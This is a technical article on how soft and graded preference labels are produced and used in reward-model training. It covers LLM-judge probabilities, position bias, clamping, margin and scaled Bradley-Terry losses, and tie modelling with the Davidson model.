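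Here the event is that A is better. Of the four sources, only this one requires the comparison to have an answer. If the comparison is open, the event isn't well defined, and a stated 50% is hard to interpret. The wording of the request can also change the event. "How sure are you that A is better?" is about the judge's own belief, while "What percentage of people would prefer A?" calls for a forecast of a vote. A judge could reasonably answer 50% to the first question and 60% to the second. A developer can check the accuracy of either answer only against measured errors or actual votes.

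### Five labels for one pair

The table applies all of these methods to the silent friend example, using invented numbers. It has five rows because votes across people and votes across principles are listed separately.

| Source | What the developer does | Label for A | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads them in both orders, gets 0.8 and 0.5, and averages | 0.65 | The judge writes the option for A, in an order chosen at random |
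| Repeated runs | Runs the judge 20 times with reasoning, and 18 runs pick A | 0.9 | The next run picks A |
| Human votes | Asks 100 raters, and 60 pick A | 0.6 | The next rater from this pool picks A |
| Principles | Applies care, usefulness and privacy, and the first two favour A | 0.67 | A principle drawn at random favours A |
| Stated confidence | Asks the judge how sure it is, and it answers "75%" | 0.75 | A is better |

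The repeated runs could reach 0.9 because the judge's reasoning usually raises the possibility that the friend is ill, though the prompt gives no evidence of it. The 0.9 would then reflect how this judge tends to reason, and people who read the same prompt may think of other possibilities.

The labels also respond to different changes. Lowering the temperature changes the share of repeated runs but not the human votes. Recruiting older raters may change the human votes but not the judge's token probabilities. Deleting the privacy principle from the count raises the fourth label to 1. News that the friend is in hospital would probably change all five labels, which is the main reason to treat them as related. A developer who mixes labels from several sources in one dataset should probably record each label's source, since the training loss is computed the same way for every 0.65.

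### Averaging over both orders

Token probabilities need a correction for position bias. Lee and colleagues measured the bias by showing each pair of summaries to the judge twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often it picked the same position both times.

| Judge | Picked the same position both times | Position it usually favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First (94%) |
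| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second (99%) |

The smallest judge picked by position more often than by content. Human raters had been highly confident about these pairs, so the bias might be worse on comparisons with no settled answer.

Averaging the two probabilities, as the researchers did, removes the advantage of either position, but it also pulls labels towards 0.5, and a stronger position bias pulls them further. Suppose that A's log-odds of being preferred are d based on content alone, and that appearing first adds a fixed amount b to a response's log-odds. The judge then gives A a probability of σ(d + b) when A appears first and σ(d − b) when it appears second. Take b = 2, a strong bias. If content alone would give A a probability of 0.9, the two readings are 0.985 and 0.55, and their average is 0.77. If content alone would give 0.6, the readings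 are 0.92 and 0.17, and their average is 0.54.

If position adds a fixed amount, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers d exactly. Real judges may not be that regular. Storing both readings is safest, because a large difference between them reveals a problem that the average hides.

Averaging probabilities is still much better than combining verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared the two using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, which reasoned before choosing "better", "worse" or "tie". The model judged each pair of responses in both orders. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two scored 56.7% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict scored 73.1%. The model often favoured the same position in both orders, but gave it a higher probability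 when the better response was there.

### Clamping labels after reasoning

Bai and colleagues first used the judge's normalised probabilities for options (A) and (B) as training targets, without having the judge reason first. They found that these soft labels led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1. When they then asked the judge to think step by step, its reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the probabilities that followed were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers describe these probabilities as poorly calibrated.

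To address this, they clamped the labels, replacing any number outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to between 20% and 80% slightly improved results, and clamping to between 40% and 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Models trained without clamping gave more extreme responses. The researchers present this as a qualitative impression and give no figures for the comparison.

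If nearly every raw number is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, which makes it a hard label with a milder target. For example, Response A about the silent friend would get 0.6 against both the respectful Response B and the mocking Response C.

Clamping improved the results, which is evidence against reading the raw number as a measure of how undecided a comparison is. If the raw numbers had separated open pairs from obvious ones, clamping would have destroyed useful information and the results should have got worse. The raw numbers may still have contained some of this information, but the harm from extreme targets outweighed it. Reasoning can't settle an open comparison, because it adds no facts about the friend and doesn't make the principle any clearer. It can legitimately settle a comparison that has an answer, for instance by drawing the judge's attention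 to a message it had overlooked. That would explain confident labels on some pairs, but hardly on almost all of them.

A clamped label of 0.6 in that dataset reflects a limit the researchers chose because the resulting model behaved better, so it doesn't measure how undecided the comparison was either. Someone who found the labels without this explanation might conclude that every comparison was close to undecided.

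Bai and colleagues recognised that they could have obtained soft labels by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each pair. In a separate test of how well models identify the better response, they found that averaging over five samples gave a small improvement. Lee and colleagues found instead that their judge's agreement with human raters fell, from 78.0% of summary pairs with one piece of reasoning at temperature 0 to 76.2% with sixteen pieces at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% with sixteen at temperature 1.

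The averaging itself was probably not the cause, since four samples gave almost the same figures as sixteen. Higher temperatures may produce worse reasoning, as the researchers suggest. Their measure also rounds every label to a winner before comparing it with the human choice, so it can't show whether a label of 0.6 was more informative than a label of 0.99.

These designs are several years old, and current practice may differ. Anthropic's January 2026 post about Claude's constitution mentions rankings by Claude, but Claude could produce these with or without probabilities, so the post doesn't show whether the company still uses soft labels.

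### What the judge's spread contains

Bai and colleagues used a different kind of model when they added reasoning, so their work doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran the same judges, GPT-4o and three smaller models, with and without it. The judges either scored each response alone from 1 to 9, scored both responses together, or chose between them. For each judge, Wang and colleagues compared taking the most likely verdict or score with taking the mean of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

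Suppose a judge scores Response A as 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and Response B as 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, which is a tie, but the mean scores are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, which favour A.

The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges score responses separately, most of this advantage comes from ties. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same most likely score on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean identified the better response in 69% of those pairs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 72%. Where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

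So the less likely answers contain information that is lost when only a single verdict is kept. But accuracy here means agreement with a known winner. The researchers measured it on RewardBench, where every pair has a chosen and a rejected response, and on the MT-Bench pairs for which all the human judgments agreed on the winner. The result is good evidence that a judge's probabilities help with close calls that have an answer, but weak evidence that they help with comparisons that have none.

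Reasoning reduced the spread of answers for both judges the researchers report on. The table gives the average standard deviation when the judge chose between two responses, where a fifty-fifty split has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Judge and dataset | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
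| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

If more than 2.4% of comparisons were split evenly, the average would exceed 0.012. But human judges disagreed or called a tie on 682 of the same 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons (38%), even though 853 had only one judge and so could not show disagreement. A developer who reads GPT-4o's token probabilities after the model has reasoned will find almost no undecided comparisons, however many the dataset contains.

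Reasoning can make a judge's verdicts more accurate while making its probabilities less accurate. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench responses, reasoning raised its accuracy on the unanimous pairs from 85.9% to 87.3%. It also raised the mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.136 on the full dataset, where the target was the average human judgment. The smaller models needed reasoning much more when they chose directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. When judges gave scores instead, leaving out the reasoning improved the accuracy of the mean in most cases.

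Wang and colleagues also asked whether judges' answers are more spread out where people disagree. On the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human judgment, the rank correlation between the judge's spread and the humans' spread was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, and between −0.04 and 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are weak, but even a perfect measure of openness would correlate imperfectly with the humans' spread, because each comparison had only about 2.6 human judgments on average. Two people drawn from a population that splits 60–40, for example, will agree 52% of the time. The researchers found no correlation on another set of human preferences, HelpSteer2-Preference, where both judges had severe position bias.

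### Running the same judge again, or a different one

Labels made by repeating a judgment assume that variation in the judge's answers is informative. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, examined this variation by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The pairs were deliberately close in quality. Both responses were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

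The main measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. Soft labels made from these runs would therefore be near 0 or 1 for most pairs and closer to 0.5 for a minority.

Yagubyan finds this suspicious because the same judges gave the two responses nearly equal scores, differing on average by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But when both responses score above 9 out of 10, the scale has little room to separate them, and a direct comparison may pick up a small but real difference that the scores miss. A judge that always prefers the slightly better response has a flip rate of zero, however small the difference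 is.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how OpenAI's servers carry out the computation. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so even a label averaged over many runs is specific to the judge and prompt that produced it.

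Yagubyan calculates that 11 runs are enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. That helps someone who wants a stable winner, but a soft label requires an estimate of the share of runs favoring each option. If the true share is 0.6, an estimate from 11 runs has a standard error of 0.15, and getting within 0.1 of the true share 95% of the time takes about 92 runs. The pairs with the most evenly divided runs, which soft labels are meant to identify, also need the most runs for the same precision.

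Running one judge more times can't show what a different judge would choose. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%). On three of the other seven, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. A developer who used only GPT-4o-mini might record a label near 1 for a pair that the other model consistently calls a tie. Pooling the two judges' verdicts would make the label reflect such disagreements, but two votes allow only 0, 0.5 or 1, and models from one company may share mistakes.

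The study is small, and its design doesn't separate some of these effects. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses across runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias. GPT-4o-mini chose Response A in the majority of runs on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan reports this as a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own responses, since it wrote every Response A. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges.

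### Training a judge to predict human votes

If a developer wants the label to be the probability that a human rater picks A, it makes sense to train the judge to predict raters' choices. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to match the distribution of human evaluations for each item instead of a single correct verdict. The judge's token probability is then a forecast of how a rater will vote, which the developer can test by collecting more votes.

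This requires several human ratings per item, the expense AI judges were meant to avoid, though the developer may need them for only part of the data. The forecast also applies to the people who supplied the ratings. A judge trained on crowdworkers' votes about the silent friend would predict how crowdworkers split. If they all overlooked the message about her exams, an accurate forecast would give the wrong response a label near 1.

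## Labels on a scale: strength of preference, confidence and margins

A graded label records a grade as well as the winner. Raters usually pick the grade from a Likert scale, an ordered list of options such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Depending on the wording, the grade can record how much better the preferred response is (strength), how sure the rater is (confidence), or how many other people would pick the same response (agreement). A dataset can contain one of these while the training loss treats it as another.

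### Where strength, confidence and agreement come apart

The three often go together, since a large difference is usually easy to see. The table gives invented cases in which they don't.

| Pair | Strength | Confidence | Raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A about the silent friend, with and without an offer of soup | Slight | High | 97 of 100 prefer the soup |
| Responses A and B, when raters feel strongly about either company or privacy | Large, in opposite directions | High | 50 of 100 prefer A |
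| Two doses of a medicine, one of them dangerous, judged by people with no medical training | Large | Low | About 50 of 100 pick the safe dose |
| Two answers to an obscure history question, where the wrong one sounds a little more plausible | Large | Low | 90 of 100 pick the wrong one |

In the history example, agreement is much higher than any rater's confidence, because all the raters favor the same answer based on the same weak hint. Using pharmacists as raters would completely change the results for the medicine example, but it might not change the disagreement about company and privacy at all.

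The Bradley-Terry model ties strength of preference to agreement. A 97% majority for the soup requires a score gap of 3.5 even if the improvement is small, and an even split over company and privacy requires a gap of zero even if people feel strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a reward model of this kind can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores.

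### What the grades ask

Meta's researchers collected over a million graded comparisons for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters had to choose a winner and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option mixes strength with confidence. A rater would choose it when two answers are almost identical, but also when they know that one of two doses is dangerous and can't tell which. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest grade for Llama 3 as "marginally better", so Meta seems to have dropped the reference to being unsure.

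The mixed wording makes one of Meta's observations hard to interpret. The share of comparisons with the lowest grade rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Meta attributes this to improving models, which left raters with two equally good responses. But Meta had also asked raters to write increasingly complex prompts, so they may also have become less sure of their choices.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a scale that more clearly measures strength. Raters could say that either response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", coded as 1, 2 or 3 with a sign for the direction. They could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The same raters had already scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the average preference correlated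 at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. This is good evidence that the grades measure strength, although raters who had just given two scores probably tried to be consistent with them.

When raters directly compared two responses with the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who computes grades by subtracting separate scores would miss these preferences and record all of those pairs as ties.

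### Three losses that use grades

Let d be the score the current reward model assigns to the winner minus the score it assigns to the loser. The ordinary hard-label loss is −log σ(d), and each of the three methods changes it differently.

The margin loss from *Llama 2* subtracts a number m that depends on the grade:

loss = −log σ(d − m).

Meta tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the highest grade to the lowest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The margin shifts the whole loss curve, so reaching the same loss takes a wider gap between the two responses' scores. The loss keeps falling after the gap exceeds the margin, so the margin isn't a target at which training stops. The lowest grade has a margin of zero, so a label of "unsure" trains the model exactly as an ordinary hard label does.

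The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced, multiplies the loss by the grade:

loss = −m log σ(d).

A pair graded "much better" counts as if it appeared in the dataset three times. This gives it more weight relative to other pairs, but the model still gets no signal that a gap can be too wide.

Liu and colleagues instead convert the grade into a number between 0 and 1 and train on it with the usual soft-label loss. On their five-level scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and "same" 0.5, and the two grades that favour the other response become 0.25 and 0.

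Suppose the reward model already scores Response A 2 points above Response B, and a rater marks A as better. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. The margin loss and the scaled loss both use m = 1 for "slightly better" and m = 3 for the top grade.

| Loss | Push if A is "slightly better" | Push if A has the top grade | Gap with the lowest loss, "slightly better" |
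|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.12 | 0.12 | None: wider is always better |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.73 | None |
| Scaled | 0.12 | 0.36 | None |
| Grade as probability | −0.13 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

Only the last method narrows the gap when the rater sees a slight difference. The margin and scaled losses treat a slight preference as weaker evidence than a strong one, but still as evidence for a winner.

The methods also differ when raters disagree. If 100 raters compare A with B, 60 prefer A, and the developer keeps every label, the gap that gives the lowest average loss depends on the method.

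| Grades | Hard labels | Margin | Scaled | Grade as probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 say A is slightly better, 40 say B is slightly better | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 60 say A is much better, 40 say B is much better | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 60 say A is slightly better, 40 say B is much better | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.20 |

A gap of 2.32 corresponds to a predicted vote share of 91%, so the margin loss turns a 60–40 split between people with strong views into near-consensus, the opposite of what a developer who cares about undecided comparisons would want. The scaled loss keeps the 60–40 split when everyone gives the same grade. When the minority feels more strongly, the minority wins, as in a vote where people with stronger preferences get more ballots. Some developers may want that, but the gap then no longer predicts how many people prefer A.

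### When a grade can stand for a probability

Liu and colleagues need one assumption to justify using grades as soft labels. If Z is the number assigned to a randomly chosen rater's grade, then for every prompt x and pair of responses y₁ and y₂,

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ is preferred to y₂ | x).

The right-hand side is the share of the whole population that prefers the first response. Individual raters can misjudge that share, as long as their grades average out to it. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

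They also say that the assumption is no stricter than the one already made for binary labels, but this seems doubtful. With binary labels, the average vote matches the population's preference as long as the raters are a random sample who vote honestly. Grades also require raters' use of words like "slightly" to average out to the right number. People at Galton's competition were all guessing the ox's weight, whereas a rater who marks "slightly better" usually isn't estimating anyone else's opinion.

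The condition fails in the soup example. If 97 raters say that the version with soup is slightly better and three say it is slightly worse, the average of Z is 0.735 instead of 0.97, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.0 instead of 3.5. The condition also fails if cautious raters avoid the top grade, because that pulls the labels for obvious pairs towards 0.5. Strong feelings are less of a problem. If 60 raters say A is much better and 40 say B is much better, the average is 0.6, which matches the share of raters who prefer A.

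Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the first response. Raters would then judge how many people share a preference instead of how strong it is. They may find this hard, and they may well overestimate how many people share their view. Even if they all knew the true share, their average label could be wrong. If the share were 60%, for example, each rater would choose the nearest grade, "same", and the average would be 0.5. To average 0.6, 60% of them would have to answer "same" and 40% "slightly better".

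### Comparisons with binary labels

Meta tested the margin loss and found small gains. The table gives the percentage of held-out helpfulness comparisons on which the reward model picked the same winner as the rater.

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
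| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margins improved accuracy most where raters saw a significant difference and slightly reduced it on the closest pairs. Margins also made the reward model's scores more extreme, splitting them into a high group and a low group. Meta's researchers noted that later training can be sensitive to such changes in the scores and recommended more work on calibration.

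Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the margin and scaled losses with the ordinary loss, which uses hard labels, in a reward model based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% and the scaled loss 92.7%. When they first trained the model to predict helpfulness scores, these figures rose to 92.7% for the ordinary loss, 93.0% for margin and 93.7% for scaled. The scaled loss's advantage mostly disappeared when they applied the losses directly to a language model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts scored by an AI judge, the models trained with the ordinary, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

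Liu and colleagues reported larger gains, but with simulated labels rather than human grades. A strong existing reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five levels at random so that the unbiasedness condition held exactly. They then trained two small models and tested them on RewardBench. The Llama-based model scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% when trained on the probabilities themselves. The Gemma-based model scored 82.4% with binary labels, 85.8% with either three or five levels, and 87.0% with the probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a middle level, and very little from adding "slightly better" and "slightly worse".

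According to the theory behind the experiment, finer labels should help when the condition holds because they are less noisy. Binary and graded labels have the same average, so they lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but with limited data the binary labels give the model more random variation to overfit. For example, a pair with a true share of 0.6 gets a binary label of 0 or 1, while the finer scale gives it 0.5 or 0.75. If real grades are biased, a developer would have to weigh the reduced noise against the bias.

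More recent results concern vote shares, which measure agreement directly. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on datasets with several annotators per pair, including MultiPref and data from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a multilingual human-annotated collection. They compared soft labels made from the annotators' votes with hard labels for the majority's choice. The table shows the accuracy of models based on Llama-3.2-3B on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P.

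| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote share | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote share | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons, and the predicted probabilities were also more accurate in those three. On MultiPref, the exception, vote shares lost almost as much accuracy as they gained in the other three combined. This method counts each annotator as a plain vote for one response, so the results don't show whether strength of preference would have added anything. Fang and colleagues also didn't test the margin or scaled losses.

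### How differently raters use a scale

All these methods assume that a grade means roughly the same thing whoever gives it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence on this from a study of Chinese painting. They recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three categories of painting, and each group judged 50 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The specialists first rated each painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

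The 15 experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had studied reference paintings for each level and could look at them again while rating. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time and another 81%. In the pairwise task, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%. The experts didn't all see the same paintings, but the researchers had chosen good, medium and poor examples in every category, so differences between the paintings are unlikely to explain most of the spread.

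The experts agreed more when they compared pairs of paintings than when they rated them. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues also derived verdicts on the same pairs from the ratings, and these were unanimous for 28.7%. Some of this difference probably arises because a five-point scale forces experts to give many paintings the same score. But the experts' rankings also agreed more when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings, scoring 0.795 and 0.697 respectively on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

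A preference grade has some of the weaknesses of a rating. Raters seem fairly consistent in choosing which response is better, but they may grade the size of the difference in very different ways. An expert who mostly gives ratings of 1 and 5 would probably also say "much better" where a cautious colleague says "better". Under the large *Llama 2* margins, those two grades give margins of 3 and 2 for the same perceived difference. A developer can correct for this by rescaling each rater's grades, but only if the dataset records who gave each grade and the raters saw similar pairs.

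Using a single AI judge removes differences between raters, but the judge's own tendencies affect every label, such as GPT-4o's tendency to give multiples of 5. Zhao and colleagues also had AI models score the paintings from 1 to 5 and checked how well the resulting order matched a benchmark based on the experts' judgments. The rank correlation was 0.746 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.504 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Qwen's correlation rose to 0.638 when it compared the paintings in pairs and the researchers computed scores from those comparisons. The benchmark's order comes mainly from the experts' own pairwise comparisons, which may give the pairwise method an advantage.

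The researchers then used Qwen's pairwise verdicts to train the same model to score paintings directly, weighting the pairs in a way that resembles the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair had a definite winner, unless the two scores were equal, and a weight that grew with the difference in scores up to a limit. The average correlation with the benchmark was 0.709 with the weights and 0.660 without them. Zhao and colleagues call this "confidence-weighted" training, but the weight measures strength of preference, because it depends on the size of the difference. They give close pairs less weight because errors in the scores can easily reverse the winner. The weight is therefore a reasonable guide to how reliable a label is, but the model learns least from the pairs most likely to have no settled answer.

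### Whether a low grade marks an open comparison

A grade near the middle of the scale can arise in several ways, so it is an ambiguous sign of an undecided comparison. Each rater may see little difference or be unsure, or the developer may have averaged strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Two raters who give −1 and +1 have the same average as two who give −3 and +3.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an overall grade of 0 means that raters disagreed about which response was better, because no rater could choose 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. They first removed the 10% of pairs on which those three grades were more than two points apart. They then removed the pairs with an overall grade of 0, which made up 22% of the rest, because they thought these labels might only add noise.

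If a pair survives these two filters with three grades, those three raters chose the same winner, although a fourth or fifth rater may have disagreed. This is because three grades that include both a preference for A and a preference for B, and lie within two points of each other, must all be −1 or +1. Two slight preferences against one then average to a third of a point, which rounds to 0. Comparing the margin and scaled losses on this dataset can therefore show which one makes better use of strength, but not how either would handle a pair that divides people.

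The filters also raised the measured agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.843 and then to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but deleting the pairs on which people disagree would raise it even if the raters were careless. Liu and colleagues report that Meta also filtered its data for Llama 3, training only on pairs with the top two grades and treating those grades as the same.

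Grades are more informative when the developer keeps each rater's grade separate. To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues took those on which annotators preferred different responses and excluded any on which everyone had only a slight preference or saw a tie. This left disagreements in which at least one person felt strongly. A vote count alone would have mixed the two groups, and an average grade could have made a strong disagreement look like a tie. For pairs with several raters, a developer could store the average grade along with the average size of the grades, ignoring direction. Grades of −1 and +1 have the same average as grades of −3 and +3, but their average size is 1 rather than 3.

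Most pairs have only one rater, but the *Llama 2* results suggest that a single rater's grade predicts, to some extent, what other people would choose. Reward models matched the rater's choice much more often when the grade was high, and Meta reports that human raters also agreed with one another more on those pairs. However, Meta's final reward models matched 80.7% of the "significantly better" labels for helpfulness and 94.3% of those for safety. The reward models may account for some of that difference, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that a given phrase corresponds to the same probability in every subject.

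A developer can estimate the average soft label for each grade by giving a second rater a sample of pairs from that grade. If the second rater picks the same winner on 75% of the pairs marked "slightly better", then 0.75 is a reasonable average label for that grade. Individual pairs could still range from evenly split to nearly unanimous, and the developer would need several more raters per pair to tell them apart.

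## Ties and "either is acceptable" answers: what forced choices cannot show

If every rater has to name a winner, collecting more votes makes the vote share more precise but can't show how many raters were undecided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick Response A in the silent friend comparison. All 100 may have had a preference, or 50 may have had none and picked a response only because the form required it. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases. Forced choices don't measure the tie mass, which is the probability that a rater would answer "neither is better" if that option were available.

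### Many tie masses behind one vote share

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices do not identify tie mass, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow it down to one value. Let q be the share of forced choices that go to A, and let u be the tie mass. The following shares produce the same q for every u from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

P(A) = (1 − u)q,  P(tie) = u,  P(B) = (1 − u)(1 − q).

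If q = 0.6, the shares for A, tie and B could be (0.6, 0, 0.4), with nobody undecided. They could also be (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with half the raters undecided, or (0.06, 0.9, 0.04), with 90% undecided.

This formula applies when undecided raters drop out, or when they split in the same ratio as everyone else. They might instead toss a coin or favour whichever response comes first. If a fraction a of them pick A, the observed share is

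q = P(A) + a × P(tie),

and many combinations still fit. The table shows how large the tie mass could be behind a 60% share.

| How undecided raters choose | Largest tie mass that fits | Shares for A, tie and B in that case |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| 60% of them pick A | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| All of them pick A, perhaps because it comes first | 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |

In the last row, 40 raters prefer B, nobody prefers A, and A wins by 60 votes to 40.

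A developer could get some indirect evidence of which raters are undecided by asking the same raters again. If 50 of them are choosing at random, about 25 should change their answers, whereas raters with firm preferences should repeat theirs. But careless raters also change their answers, and undecided raters who always pick the first response don't. Letting raters mark a tie is a simpler way to find out who is undecided.

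### The Davidson model

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. The statistician Roger Davidson added one in 1970. If d is the gap between the two responses' scores and ν is a number that sets how common ties are, then

P(A) = exp(d/2) / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(B) = exp(−d/2) / Z,

where Z = exp(d/2) + ν + exp(−d/2), so that the three add up to 1. Setting ν to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model again. Among raters who do pick a winner, the share who pick A is σ(d) whatever the value of ν, which is why forced choices contain no information about ν when undecided raters drop out. The distributions (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) both have a gap of 0.41. The first has ν = 0 and the second ν = 2.04.

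In Davidson's version, one value of ν applies to every pair, so ties always become rarer as the gap between the scores widens. With ν = 2.04, the probability of a tie is about 0.50 when the scores are equal and 0.17 when the gap is 4.6. Zhang, Meng and colleagues instead give each pair its own ν. They write θ for d/2 and τ for log ν, so the three probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(τ) and exp(−θ).

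Letting τ vary between pairs matters for comparisons with no settled answer. Two pairs can both have a gap of zero, one because nearly everyone calls a tie and the other because half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. A model with a shared ν would predict the same share of ties for both. But estimating τ for each pair requires enough labels for that pair, with ties allowed.

### Separating preference from position bias

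An AI judge can call a tie too, but its verdicts may also depend on which response it reads first. Averaging a judge's log-odds over both orders removes a fixed position bias, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues show that this still works when the judge can call a tie. In their model, appearing first adds an amount β to θ when A is first and subtracts it when B is first. With A first, the log-odds of A against B are

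ℓ₁ = log [exp(θ + β) / exp(−θ − β)] = 2θ + 2β.

With B first, they are

ℓ₂ = log [exp(θ − β) / exp(−θ + β)] = 2θ − 2β.

Adding and subtracting gives

θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4,  β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4.

The tie parameter τ doesn't appear, because it cancels when P(A) is divided by P(B).

Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for the two replies about the silent friend.

| | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
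| A shown first | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B shown first | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Position bias removed | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The odds of A against B are 9 to 1 in the first row and 4 to 9 in the second, so ℓ₁ = 2.20 and ℓ₂ = −0.81. That gives θ = 0.35 and β = 0.75. Without the bias, the judge would favour A by 2 to 1 (last row). From the first row alone, a developer could not tell whether the judge has this mix of preference and position bias, a 9-to-1 preference for A and no bias, or no preference and a very strong bias.

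The calculation needs probabilities, but the judges in the *BayesJudge* experiments returned only verdicts. *BayesJudge* therefore assumes that each judge has a single β for all pairs, and estimates it from many pairs judged in both orders. This is a strong assumption, since a judge might rely on position more when the texts are long or the subject is unfamiliar. A developer who can read the judge's probabilities in both orders can drop this assumption and solve for β separately on each pair. That method still assumes that coming first helps A exactly as much as it helps B.

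Swapping the order also doesn't remove biases that follow the response. A judge biased towards long answers will favour the longer one in either position, and the formula will count this as preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they model only position bias, but suggest that the same method could handle differences in length, because the sign of the difference flips when the order is swapped. This seems to be a mistake, because if A is longer than B, it has the advantage in both orders, and that advantage ends up in θ.

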